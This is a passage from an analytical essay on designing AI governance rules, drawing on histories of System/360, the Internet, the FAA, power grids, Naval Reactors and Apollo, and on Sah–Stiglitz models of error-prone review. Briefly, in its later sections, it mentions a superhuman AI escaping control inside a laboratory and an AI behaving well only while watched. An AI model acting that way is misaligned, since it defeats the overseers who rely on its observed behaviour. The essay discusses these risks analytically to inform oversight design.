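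*Outside audit* matters because developers otherwise judge their own safety. Governments can introduce it late if developers have kept the evidence and there are enough qualified auditors, who may take years to train.

Rules for identity, logging and shutdown are the most urgent to set, because delay makes them harder to introduce or causes a permanent loss. They also depend on each other. An investigator cannot match a log with a list of owners if the two use different names for the same agent, and a stop order cannot reach delegated work that nobody recorded. By Brooks's argument, a small group should design these three together, even if many separate bodies handle the rest.

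Baldwin found that engineers can trace how the parts of a system depend on each other only once a working version exists, and that the people involved often don't realise what they depend on. The first version of the AI rules will therefore put some boundaries in the wrong places. IBM's architects reserved unused instruction codes for needs they could not foresee, and the designers of an identity scheme or log format could reserve space in the same way.

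### What the agent protocols leave out

Developers already share some rules, but mostly for connecting agents. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It gives an AI application a standard way to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. In April 2025, Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different companies describe their skills to each other, hand over tasks and report progress.

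Google and Anthropic no longer govern their protocols alone. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave it MCP. Companies that sell AI therefore play a large part in maintaining the shared rules, and no government has to approve changes to them.

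Of the six candidates, the protocols partly address identity and shutdown. MCP can check that an application has permission to open a database, but this does not establish who is legally responsible for the application. A2A lets one agent ask another to cancel a task but does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. Neither protocol requires a common tamper-proof log, and private technical standards cannot assign legal liability. MCP's specification directs developers to obtain users' consent but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

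*Does Modularity Coordinate?*, a study of software platforms, distinguishes interfaces, which connect an app to a platform, from design rules, which limit what goes on inside the app. MCP and A2A are interfaces in this sense, and they have made agents easier to combine. Most of the design rules that would make those combinations safer are still missing.

### The rules of 2026

The strongest law is the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, must test them for serious dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide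 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep logs and include a way to stop them. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Much of the AI regulation in the United States comes from the states. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

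State lawmakers have also taken different approaches to audits. Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against some lawsuits, which would have encouraged them to submit to inspection but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

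President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can stop following it without breaking the law.

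These measures do not yet form a common core. They overlap on testing, incident reports and audits but differ in scope and legal force, and a company may have to report the same failure to the EU and California under different rules. They mainly cover developers and their models, and include little on how one company's agents should identify themselves to another's or stop work they have passed on. Rules for these interactions are hard to add later, but governments have made the most progress on rules that could have waited.

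### Too thin to help, or too easy to thicken

Supporters of a master design can object that safety rules have to be enforced, while System/360's rules largely enforced themselves. A tape drive that ignored IBM's standard connection did not work, but an agent works just as well without keeping a log.

Part of the answer is to make safety a condition of connecting to other systems. If banks, shops and cloud providers refuse to deal with agents that lack an identity and a log, most developers will supply both. But this doesn't constrain someone who runs a model on his own computers to help design a weapon, since he doesn't need to connect it to anything. It also doesn't address the case that worries MIRI most, a superhuman system that escapes control inside the laboratory, before it deals with any outside agent. To cover that case, the shared rules would have to regulate training too, perhaps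 by requiring a licence for every large training run. The rules could still be few, but developers would no longer be free to design as they like.

Supporters of distributed design fear that the shared core will keep expanding, as the System/360 instruction set did. It began with 143 instructions, and its successor had 204 by 1981. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) suggests how far such growth could go with AI. Its plan for an economy of agents separates the powers to make rules, carry them out and judge the results, and includes more than sixty named governing institutions. The proposal is unreviewed and comes from a foundation whose system includes its own digital token, so it shows only what one designer thinks is necessary.

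IBM's addition of 61 instructions was a mild form of growth, because 39 were mainly for operating systems and old programs could ignore all of them. A new safety duty is different because everyone has to comply with it. After each accident there will be pressure to add another, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones.

Even a core that does not grow has drawbacks. According to a University of Auckland history, compatibility exposed each System/360 model to more efficient competitors, and IBM had to sell some incompatible versions. The smallest of these, the Model 20, had only 37 instructions. The family's success also constrained IBM, which could never again introduce a computer incompatible with its existing ones, according to History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing*.

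Safety duties should be easier to remove than machine instructions. If IBM had deleted an instruction, programs that used it would have failed, whereas an agent that keeps a log will still work if the law stops requiring one. Resistance would come from people, such as auditors who earn their living from a rule or officials who would be blamed if an accident followed its repeal. Legislatures could counter this by giving each new duty an expiry date, so its supporters would have to show it was still useful. An expiry date would be riskier for the identity and shutdown rules, because other developers will have built on them and a lapse could break their systems.

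## What the history of large technical systems shows

System/360 succeeded, but it is only one case. Five other systems make a harder test, and none of them wholly supports either side of the argument. People who favour incremental design usually cite the Internet, American air traffic control and electricity grids, while people who favour central control cite the US Navy's reactors and the Apollo moon programme.

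### Two plans for connecting computers

In 1973 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, two researchers with American military funding, worked out a way to join separate computer networks into one. Their work became TCP/IP, the pair of protocols the Internet still runs on. About five years later, standards bodies and computer companies from many countries began planning a rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes as a comprehensive set of standards for computer networks. OSI divided the work into seven layers, from the electrical signal in the cable to the programs people use. Committees mostly wrote the standards first and expected manufacturers to build to them.

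Governments preferred OSI to the Internet protocols, TCP/IP. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed TCP/IP, which they saw as non-standard American technology. Even the American government required its agencies to buy OSI equipment from 1990, but it dropped the rule five years later because nearly everyone was using TCP/IP by then.

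TCP/IP beat the rival OSI protocols partly because it was good and partly because it was available first. Its designers tried several versions in the late 1970s and changed them as they learned. Experiments with sending speech, for example, showed that a packet of sound is useless if it arrives late. The designers therefore split their single protocol in two, so that IP forwards packets, TCP resends any that go missing, and a speech program can do without TCP. While the OSI committees were still negotiating, universities were already getting TCP/IP with their copies of the Unix operating system. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, considers this head start very important, since a network with more people on it is more useful to join.

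OSI had far more designers than TCP/IP did, although people often describe TCP/IP's success as a victory of many designers over central planning. A small group wrote the Internet protocols, and one government department paid for them and forced people to use them. The department announced that its research network, the ARPANET, would carry only the new protocols from 1 January 1983. Managers had already switched off the old protocol for a day in mid-1982 and for two days that autumn to show that they would enforce the change. Conway would have predicted trouble for OSI from the number of committees. Its failure is evidence against settling a whole design on paper, but not against having a central designer.

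In 1992 the Internet's own leaders also tried to decide too early. The board that oversaw its architecture chose an OSI protocol as the basis for replacing IP, which was running out of addresses, and the engineers revolted. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who helped run the standards process at the time, disputes Russell's account. He thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits, and that the engineers objected because they were still comparing the candidates when the board picked a winner.

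### Repairs that need everyone's help

Some faults in the Internet were easy to repair. In October 1986, traffic between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers that got no answer resent their packets, which worsened the congestion that had delayed the answers. Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the sites, wrote software that made computers start sending slowly and cut their rate when packets went missing. People installed it with their next Unix update. Nobody had to change the network itself, and each computer that adopted the fix reduced congestion a little.

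Security has gone much worse. Networks have used the Border Gateway Protocol since 1989 to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, but the protocol did not check whether that information was true. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered a ban on YouTube. Pakistan Telecom blocked it by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses, a company in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. In 2012 engineers published a way to verify who owns an address using signed records. These records took about twelve more years to cover half of the Internet's routes, and they confirm only where a route ends. A 2017 protocol that would check every network along the route is hardly used.

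The Domain Name System, which dates from 1983 and turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, has a similar history. In 1990 Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T, found that an attacker could feed it false answers. Engineers published a first scheme for digitally signing the answers in 1997 and rewrote it in 2005. The operators of the system's top level adopted it in 2010, but only around one in twenty .com names has signed records today.

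These fixes spread slowly because the people who install them are not the ones who benefit. A network that checks routes protects other people's customers, and a signature is useless unless somebody at the other end verifies it. Encryption for websites spread further because one website and one browser can use it without anyone else's help. Even so, it was introduced in the mid-1990s and didn't reach half of the pages loaded in Firefox until early 2017. Its spread sped up only after a non-profit began giving away the necessary certificates. The format of those certificates comes from the OSI family of standards.

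A master design from 1974 would probably have had the same security holes. The network's few users knew one another, and the kind of encryption that lets strangers communicate securely became public only in 1976. In 1983 a single department could set a date for a change because it was paying for a network of a few hundred computers. Once the network had many owners, no one could impose a repair. Of the shared AI rules that Tomašev and colleagues discuss, those for agent identity and shutdown most resemble route security, since they work only if other people's systems cooperate.

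### Three seconds a year

The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. The centrepiece of its plan to modernise air traffic control was the Advanced Automation System, which would have replaced the controllers' workstations and the computers behind them. The system would also have let the FAA merge more than 200 control centres into 23. *Air Traffic Control* (Dillingham, 1998) gives the successive estimates for the system. It is testimony to Congress from its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

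| Year of estimate | Development cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1988 | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
| 1994 | up to $7.6 billion | as late as 2003 |

In 1983 the system was thirteen years from completion. Eleven years later, it was still nine years away, and the FAA broke it up.

The requirements depended on each other, which made the plan hard to correct piece by piece. The FAA had specified that the system could malfunction for at most 3 seconds a year, when the standard for its existing equipment was two hours. To meet this limit, it planned two consoles instead of one at each approach-control position. The consoles would also display electronic versions of the paper strips controllers use to track flights. With only 23 centres, a failure at any of them would have been serious, so the other 22 had to be able to take over its traffic. Each centre could have its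 own separate backup once the FAA gave up the merger. The FAA also no longer needed the second console after it relaxed the limit to five minutes a year and kept the paper strips.

By May 1994 the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion, and GAO judged that $1.5 billion of it was wasted. The $377 million spent on modernising the high-altitude control centres was still useful, and so was about two-fifths of the billion dollars spent on new workstations for those centres. The FAA could reuse nothing from the $317 million it had spent on approach control or the $160 million on airport towers.

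The FAA then replaced the single system with smaller projects, which had mixed results. By 1998 the new high-altitude workstations were on time and within budget, partly because the FAA had made them more like the old ones. The project for approach control was at least six months late. Controllers who reviewed its equipment had raised 98 concerns, including a menu that covered aircraft positions. Incremental design depends on such feedback, but the contractor had already written much of the software by the time it arrived.

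Smaller projects continued to go wrong. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2005) found that 13 of the 16 major acquisitions it reviewed had missed their original targets for cost, schedule or performance. The largest cost increase among the 13 was about $1.5 billion, while the estimated cost of the Advanced Automation System had risen by $5.1 billion. Dividing the work did not stop projects from missing their targets, but it limited how much a single failure could cost.

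Some of the trouble came from poor management. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1997) reported that the FAA lacked five of six basic practices for estimating costs and only partly followed the sixth. The FAA also gave each estimate as an exact figure with no range of uncertainty. An agency that estimates this badly will overrun on projects of any design, so the case is weaker evidence against central planning than it appears from the totals.

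In other respects, the FAA had too little central design. GAO's February 1997 report, also titled *Air Traffic Control*, found that the agency had no common technical standards and let ten development teams choose their own. Its 54 systems used 53 programming languages. Radars and weather sensors sent data in so many incompatible formats that the FAA spent over $38 million on equipment to convert them for its main computer. That equipment was the only part of the Advanced Automation System that the FAA finished as planned. The agency had specified a new system down to the second but had not set the few standards that all its systems needed to share. Its experience fits the middle position better than either extreme.

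Incremental repair has since left the FAA with much old equipment. According to a 2024 GAO study described in AIN's *Watchdog*, the agency could not sustain, or might soon be unable to sustain, 105 of its systems. Some replacements were 10 to 13 years away, and other systems had no replacement planned. Spare parts were running out, and the technicians who understood the systems were retiring.

### Grids that grew before anyone coordinated them

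Nobody designed the electricity grid as a whole. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of the grid's growth, Thomas Hughes argued that such systems advance unevenly and that inventors concentrate on whichever part holds the rest back. He called that part a reverse salient, after the military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind. Thomas Edison's first New York power station, which opened in 1882, used low-voltage direct current and could serve only customers within about a kilometre. This short range became the reverse salient, and engineers overcame it with alternating current and transformers. They soon also built machines that converted one kind of current to the other, so owners of the older networks did not have to scrap them.

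Hughes's account of London shows the problems this kind of growth can cause. Just before the First World War, the city had 65 electricity suppliers, using ten different frequencies and dozens of voltages. A lamp or motor from one district might not work in the next, and a power station with spare capacity could not send power to a neighbouring station that was short. Local councils protected their own small stations, so the systems stayed incompatible. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, which built a national network of high-voltage lines, set a standard frequency and told selected stations when to run. Companies and councils still owned the stations and sold the power. Britain could draw on decades of experience when it wrote these rules, but it then had to pay to convert equipment people had bought under the earlier standards.

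Connecting grids lets them share power, but it also lets failures spread. In 2003, North American utilities followed voluntary reliability rules that their industry had written after a large blackout in 1965. At 14:14 on 14 August, computers began to fail at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, disabling the alarms that should have warned its operators. From 15:05, its power lines sagged into trees it had not trimmed, and three main lines shut off one after another. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a fourth major line tripped, and about six minutes later the north-eastern grid had broken into isolated fragments.

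The August 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The task force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented, and its first recommendation was to make the reliability rules compulsory, with substantial penalties. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported that the task force wanted a single body to write and enforce the rules. Congress agreed in 2005, and the first compulsory rules took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout. Hundreds of companies still design and run their own parts of the grid.

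In these cases, the parts grew separately, a failure spread from one owner's part to another's, and a central body then took charge of the connections. Even then, voluntary advice had little effect. When cold weather shut down Texas power plants in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting them against frost, but nobody required it. In February 2021 the plants froze again, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm and the power cuts.

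### Rickover's reactors

The strongest case for central control is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it from 1949 to 1982. NASA (2003), in a comparison of its own safety practices with the Navy's, reported that this one office was responsible for every stage of every naval reactor, from design and construction to crew training and disposal. By then the programme had put reactors into 210 ships and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years, and it had never had a reactor accident. (One reactor running for a year is one reactor-year.)

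A long clean record still leaves room for a serious risk. If accidents happen at a steady rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 5,400 reactor-years is

e^(−5,400 × r)

This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1 in 1,800, so the record rules out a higher accident rate with 95 per cent confidence. But fifty years without an accident could not, by statistics alone, exclude a rate of 1 in 1,800, which would mean an accident about every seventeen years with the 103 reactors the Navy had in 2003. The record also depends on what counts as an accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought flooding had probably caused an electrical fault that shut the reactor down and left the crew without power to climb. Naval Reactors does not count this as a reactor accident, though it later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor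 faster.

Rickover's office had central authority but, in the terms of the earlier table, designed step by step. It tested a full-size prototype on land in Idaho before the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea. It also built a second submarine, *Seawolf*, with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one when it gave trouble. By 2003 the programme had developed 27 plant designs. Its engineers kept revising a common set of specifications as they gained experience, and recorded the reasons for technical decisions so that their successors would know what they were changing.

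The office also worked hard to hear bad news. Managers of its field offices and contractors wrote to the director every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships wrote at least every quarter. Major decisions needed the agreement of every technical group concerned. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had a duty to look for objections themselves. About 380 people worked at headquarters, and about 25 of them reported directly to the admiral, so warnings passed through few layers of management. A world authority over AI would be much larger and would oversee companies with reasons to hide their mistakes. Naval Reactors, by contrast, had two laboratories that worked only for it and 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which depended on it for much of their business.

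Central authority alone does not explain the US Navy's reactor safety record, because the Soviet navy also controlled its reactors centrally. The Soviet navy had a fatal loss of coolant aboard the submarine K-19 in 1961, and one of its reactors exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985. The two navies differed in how much time they allowed for testing and how they treated people who reported problems.

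### How NASA reached the Moon

Of the successes, Apollo comes closest to a design settled in advance. In July 1962 NASA decided that one rocket would carry two spacecraft to the Moon, and that the smaller one would land while the other waited in lunar orbit. This choice fixed what the main parts had to do, and about 400,000 people in government, industry and universities then built them. Samuel Phillips, an air force general who had managed a missile programme, directed Apollo from 1964. He kept the parts compatible through documents that defined each connection, and no contractor could change a document without approval. Apollo cost about $25 billion. NASA's head had nearly doubled his engineers' estimate to be safe, and had told the White House to expect about $20 billion.

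NASA still learned by flying. Ten crewed Gemini flights in 1965 and 1966 gave astronauts practice at meeting and docking with another craft in orbit. Apollo 8 went around the Moon without a lander, Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 took it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. George Mueller, who ran crewed spaceflight, skipped some steps by having the complete Saturn V rocket fly on its first test instead of trying one stage at a time. The test worked, but engineers had already fired every stage on the ground and flown smaller Saturn rockets.

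The worst failure also happened on the ground, when a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967. The cabin held pure oxygen, and the crew could not open the inward-swinging hatch against the pressure. NASA replaced the hatch, the launch atmosphere and much of the flammable material, and flew its first Apollo crew 21 months after the fire. NASA's central engineering was strong from early on, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes safety work before the fire as a "loose federation" of contractors and project offices. Central attention to safety came after the fire, when Congress set up an independent safety panel and told NASA to create separate safety offices.

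Close control of the connections between parts can still miss a mismatch. The oxygen tank that exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970 contained switches made for 28 volts. In 1965 the main contractor had changed the specification to allow 65 volts from the launch pad's supply, but the company that made the tank did not change the switches, and nobody noticed. During a test, the higher voltage welded the switches shut, and the wiring inside the tank overheated and lost its insulation. The crew survived because the lander could keep them alive, a use its designers had barely considered.

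Apollo's task was also simpler than controlling AI would be. Everyone could tell whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home, and NASA could stop after six landings. A control design for AI would have to keep working for as long as people used AI, for purposes that nobody could list in advance.

### Central and local control at the same time

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems have requirements that no organisation can meet. He developed the idea after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut the supply, and part of the core melted.

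In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed such disasters to two properties of a system. Its interactions are complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly follows another, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A dam is tightly coupled because a breach leaves no time to pause, but its interactions are simple because everyone can see where the water will go. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out confusion. Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, will eventually have a serious accident however careful its staff are.

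His reasoning bears directly on who should be in control:

1. In a complex system, the people closest to a fault have to work out what is happening and respond as they think best. This needs local control.
2. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time for discussion, and one person's improvisation can upset everyone else. People have to carry out prepared orders at once, which needs central control.
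3. A system that is both needs both kinds of control at the same moment, and an organisation that trains people for one makes them worse at the other.

Researchers at Berkeley disagreed, because they had found organisations that seemed to manage it. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini based their 1991 argument on the FAA's air traffic control, flight operations on the navy's aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company. They found that these organisations, which came to be known as high-reliability organisations, changed how they worked to suit the situation. On a quiet day, a carrier runs by rank and routine. When aircraft are landing every minute or so, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can halt the landings. For certain emergencies,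 everyone follows a rehearsed drill. The organisations switch between central and local control, and people learn when to switch through long training.

This shows that Perrow's third step is too strong, but the organisations had advantages that others may lack. A carrier crew practises thousands of landings, so it gets constant feedback, and a bad landing rarely destroys the ship. Air traffic control also may not be a clear example of Perrow's worst category. Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal* that narrow routes and rules for keeping aircraft apart made the system more loosely coupled. The rules add space between aircraft, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake before two of them collide.

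The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories in its investigation of the *Columbia* disaster. For 22 years, foam had been breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the craft, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem because every shuttle had survived. In January 2003 foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. A team of engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but the managers in charge saw no need for them, and the engineers had little direct access to those managers. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its seven astronauts. The people at the centre had not used the expertise available locally, and the board concluded that the programme could not run its central and decentralised systems together.

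The *Columbia* accident is also awkward for supporters of incremental design, who rely on people noticing faults. NASA's staff had noticed the fault that destroyed the shuttle on many earlier flights, but because it had done no serious harm, they wrongly concluded that it was safe.

The board recommended a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements but not for budgets or schedules. It cited Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks air force rockets before launch. Launches with that check failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The air force may also have used better-proven rockets, which could explain part of the difference.

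Networks of AI agents could easily have both of Perrow's properties, because the agents pass work to each other in ways their owners may not foresee and act in seconds. People cannot hand control to one another, as a carrier crew does, if a failure is over before anyone notices it. The aircraft separation rules are a better model. A central body can set delays, required pauses, and limits on how much one agent may spend or delegate. Such rules would make AI systems slower and less profitable, but they would give the people nearest to a fault time to use what they know.

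### What repetition does to costs

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large projects, has the widest data on how plans turn out. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 per cent of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun differs greatly between types of project. In the table, extreme overruns are those of at least 50 per cent, adjusted for inflation.

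| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Projects with an extreme overrun | Average size of the extreme overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% |

Flyvbjerg's main explanation is modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders get better with each one, and a bad panel is cheap to replace. A nuclear plant is usually a large, partly new design that earns nothing until all of it works. A city that hosts the Olympics typically has no experience of hosting and cannot move the deadline. The estimate for the Advanced Automation System rose by 204 per cent, which would put it among the extreme overruns for information technology but well below the average for that group.

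Other differences may explain part of the pattern. Solar panels are simple and safe, whereas a nuclear plant has to satisfy regulators who may change their requirements halfway through construction. Modular projects also tend to be smaller and quicker, which leaves less time for things to go wrong. The data cover only budgets and schedules, and a project that meets both can still be dangerous.

The figures also give little support to the idea of many designers. Solar farms are predictable because factories make millions of panels to a settled design. This favours trying things on a small scale and repeating what works, which a central body could do as well as a market. Copies of one AI model, however, share its hidden faults, a drawback of repetition that cost data cannot show.

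### How far the record applies to AI

Arguments from these cases to AI should account for how the cases became well known. Audits describe the Advanced Automation System in detail because taxpayers paid for it and Congress wanted to know where the money went. Thousands of small networks and products grew one step at a time, failed and left hardly any records, so the surviving evidence makes incremental growth look more successful than it was. Past cases also cannot include the kind of failure that most worries MIRI, because no historian could describe a technology that had destroyed everyone who used it. This omission favours optimists on both sides.

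It is also hard to say which method made these projects succeed, because they mixed the two. The Internet's largely distributed development included a 1983 deadline set by the Pentagon, and NASA flew Gemini before it carried out its master design for Apollo. There is no pair of otherwise similar systems that people built by different methods, so these cases can show that a method is workable but not how much better it is than another.

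AI also changes faster than electricity systems did. Britain took more than forty years to get from its first public power stations to a national grid, and North America took almost four years to turn the lessons of one blackout into binding rules. AI developers release a new generation of models in less than four years, so the method of repair that suited electricity may produce its first rule for AI several generations too late.

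The most important limit of these five cases is that none involved parts that could plan against their designers. A reactor runs the same whether or not inspectors are on board, so when engineers at Naval Reactors found no fault in a pump, they could treat this as evidence that the pump was sound. If, as MIRI warns, an AI may behave well only because it is being watched, a clean record would be much weaker evidence, and the experience of the two navies, the FAA and NASA would be a poor guide to interpreting it.

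People have sometimes acted as intelligent opponents of distributed systems. In 2000 and 2001, traders at the energy company Enron exploited the rules of California's new electricity market. They scheduled power in ways that made the lines look overloaded, then collected payments for relieving the problem. The people who wrote the rules had not foreseen this, and federal regulators took about a year to impose effective price limits across the western states. Attackers on the Internet have also found weaknesses faster than its owners have fixed them. Distributed systems have done worst where they faced intelligent opponents. Because those opponents were human, investigators could understand Enron's schemes once they had its memos, and police could arrest people. If AI systems were more capable than their inspectors, people might not be able to understand what the systems were doing or stop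 them.

This limit weakens both positions. Incremental design relies on people to repair faults that the parts may hide, and master design requires people to foresee the moves of a system that looks for gaps. OSI's committees and the FAA struggled to write complete specifications even for machines that did not try to evade them, so the lesson that a large untested specification is likely to be wrong applies at least as strongly to AI. That does not mean it is safe to start without one.

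The case for enforceable shared rules holds up better because it depends on how companies behave, not on the technology they use. FirstEnergy left its trees untrimmed when the rules were voluntary, and network operators put off securing their routes while others suffered the consequences. AI developers would be similarly tempted to neglect agent identity or shutdown, even if no AI system ever schemed against anyone. The record also supports having the rules enforced by a body that can revise them and that hears from the people who operate the systems, as Rickover's office did. We cannot infer from the record whether such a body would have time to revise its rules after an AI failure.

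## Whether mistakes can be corrected after they happen

Repairing faults as they appear works only if people notice a fault, survive it and fix it before it does much more harm. They don't have to succeed every time, but how often they must succeed depends on how much harm a bad system does, how much benefit a good one brings, and how many bad ones get deployed. A model from economics relates these quantities.

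### One approval or two

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising people who make mistakes. Two evaluators judge a proposed project, and each can tell the other only whether it looks good or bad. In a hierarchy both must approve the project, while in a polyarchy either can approve it, so a project that one rejects gets another chance.

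Suppose each of two evaluators approves 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. If they judge independently, both misjudge a project 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Both must be wrong for a polyarchy to reject a good project or for a hierarchy to approve a bad one.

| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 20% |
| Polyarchy | 96% | 36% |
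| Hierarchy | 64% | 4% |

The polyarchy misses fewer good projects and the hierarchy lets through fewer bad ones, so the better choice depends on what each mistake costs. Say that a good project gains g, a bad one loses L, and 90 projects in every 100 are good. The polyarchy approves an extra 32 per cent of the good projects, which is 28.8 of them, and an extra 32 per cent of the bad ones, which is 3.2. The hierarchy therefore does better if

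3.2 × L > 28.8 × g, or L > 9g

For the general case, let a be the share of projects that are good, and let p and q be the chances that an evaluator approves a good project and a bad one. The hierarchy does better if

(1 − a) × L × q(1 − q) > a × g × p(1 − p)

The terms p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) appear because the two organisations treat a project differently only when the evaluators disagree about it. In the example, the evaluators disagree equally often about good and bad projects, so a split vote is no evidence of a project's quality, and 90 per cent of the projects with a split vote are good, the same share as among all projects.

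With stricter evaluators, who each approve only 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones, the hierarchy is better only when L exceeds 24g. One approval from a strict evaluator is already good evidence, and requiring a second means rejecting many good projects. In a longer version of the model, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour a polyarchy more plausible than those that favour a hierarchy.

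That judgement is reasonable for ordinary business, where a failed product rarely loses many times what a successful one earns. But an AI system that helped someone make a pathogen could do thousands of times as much harm as a good system does good, and at that level a second approval isn't enough either. Of the 100 projects, the hierarchy approves 57.6 good ones and 0.4 bad ones, so it would do better to approve nothing once L passes 144g. Adding evaluators and requiring all of them to agree raises this limit quickly.

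| Evaluators who must all approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Loss above which approving nothing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 36g |
| 2 | 64% | 4% | 144g |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 9,216g |
| 10 | 11% | 0.00001% | about 9.4 million g |

With ten evaluators, even a very dangerous technology could be worth pursuing, but they would reject nearly nine in ten good projects. The figures also assume that the evaluators make mistakes independently, which is hard to arrange.

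### Mixed organisations

Sah and Stiglitz point out that most real organisations mix the two forms. Suppose two separate pairs of evaluators consider each project. Both members of a pair must agree, but either pair can approve. Together they approve 87 per cent of good projects and 8 per cent of bad ones, which is better on both counts than one evaluator. Four such groups, arranged in the same way, approve 94 per cent of good projects and 1.2 per cent of bad ones. With enough levels the errors almost disappear, but the cost of sixteen or sixty-four evaluators stops people from going that far.

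Several competing companies, each with its own internal review, loosely resemble this arrangement. The risk of serious harm from errors is therefore a reason for more checks on each release, but it is not enough to justify having only one developer.

Sah and Stiglitz argue that a central authority can do worse than a polyarchy, even though it can always delegate. An authority with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when something goes wrong, so it has to keep collecting information to know when. Only a firm commitment to stay out would make it equivalent to a polyarchy. Selecting people is another weakness. If the person at the top chooses both his own successor and his deputy's, the two successors are more likely to be both competent or both incompetent than if he and his deputy each chose their own.

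Sah and Stiglitz mention that the case for the hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect others. Suppose a bad AI system would do 50g of harm to society, but its developer would bear only 5g of it. The developer would prefer to need one approval, but society would be better off if two were required.

The basic model leaves out what happens after somebody approves a project. If people can repair a bad decision afterwards, the average loss falls. Suppose a bad system costs 1,000g when nobody stops it but only 2g when somebody catches it early. In the original example, the polyarchy is better if the average loss is below 9g, so people would have to catch more than 99.3 per cent of bad systems early. If a bad system that nobody stopped cost 100g instead, catching 93 per cent would be enough. Incremental design can therefore tolerate some missed faults when the damage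 is moderate, but almost none when it is extreme.

### Ten developers

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), the model covers any number of members. If any one of n members can approve a project, and each wrongly approves a bad one with probability q, the chance that the bad project goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)^n

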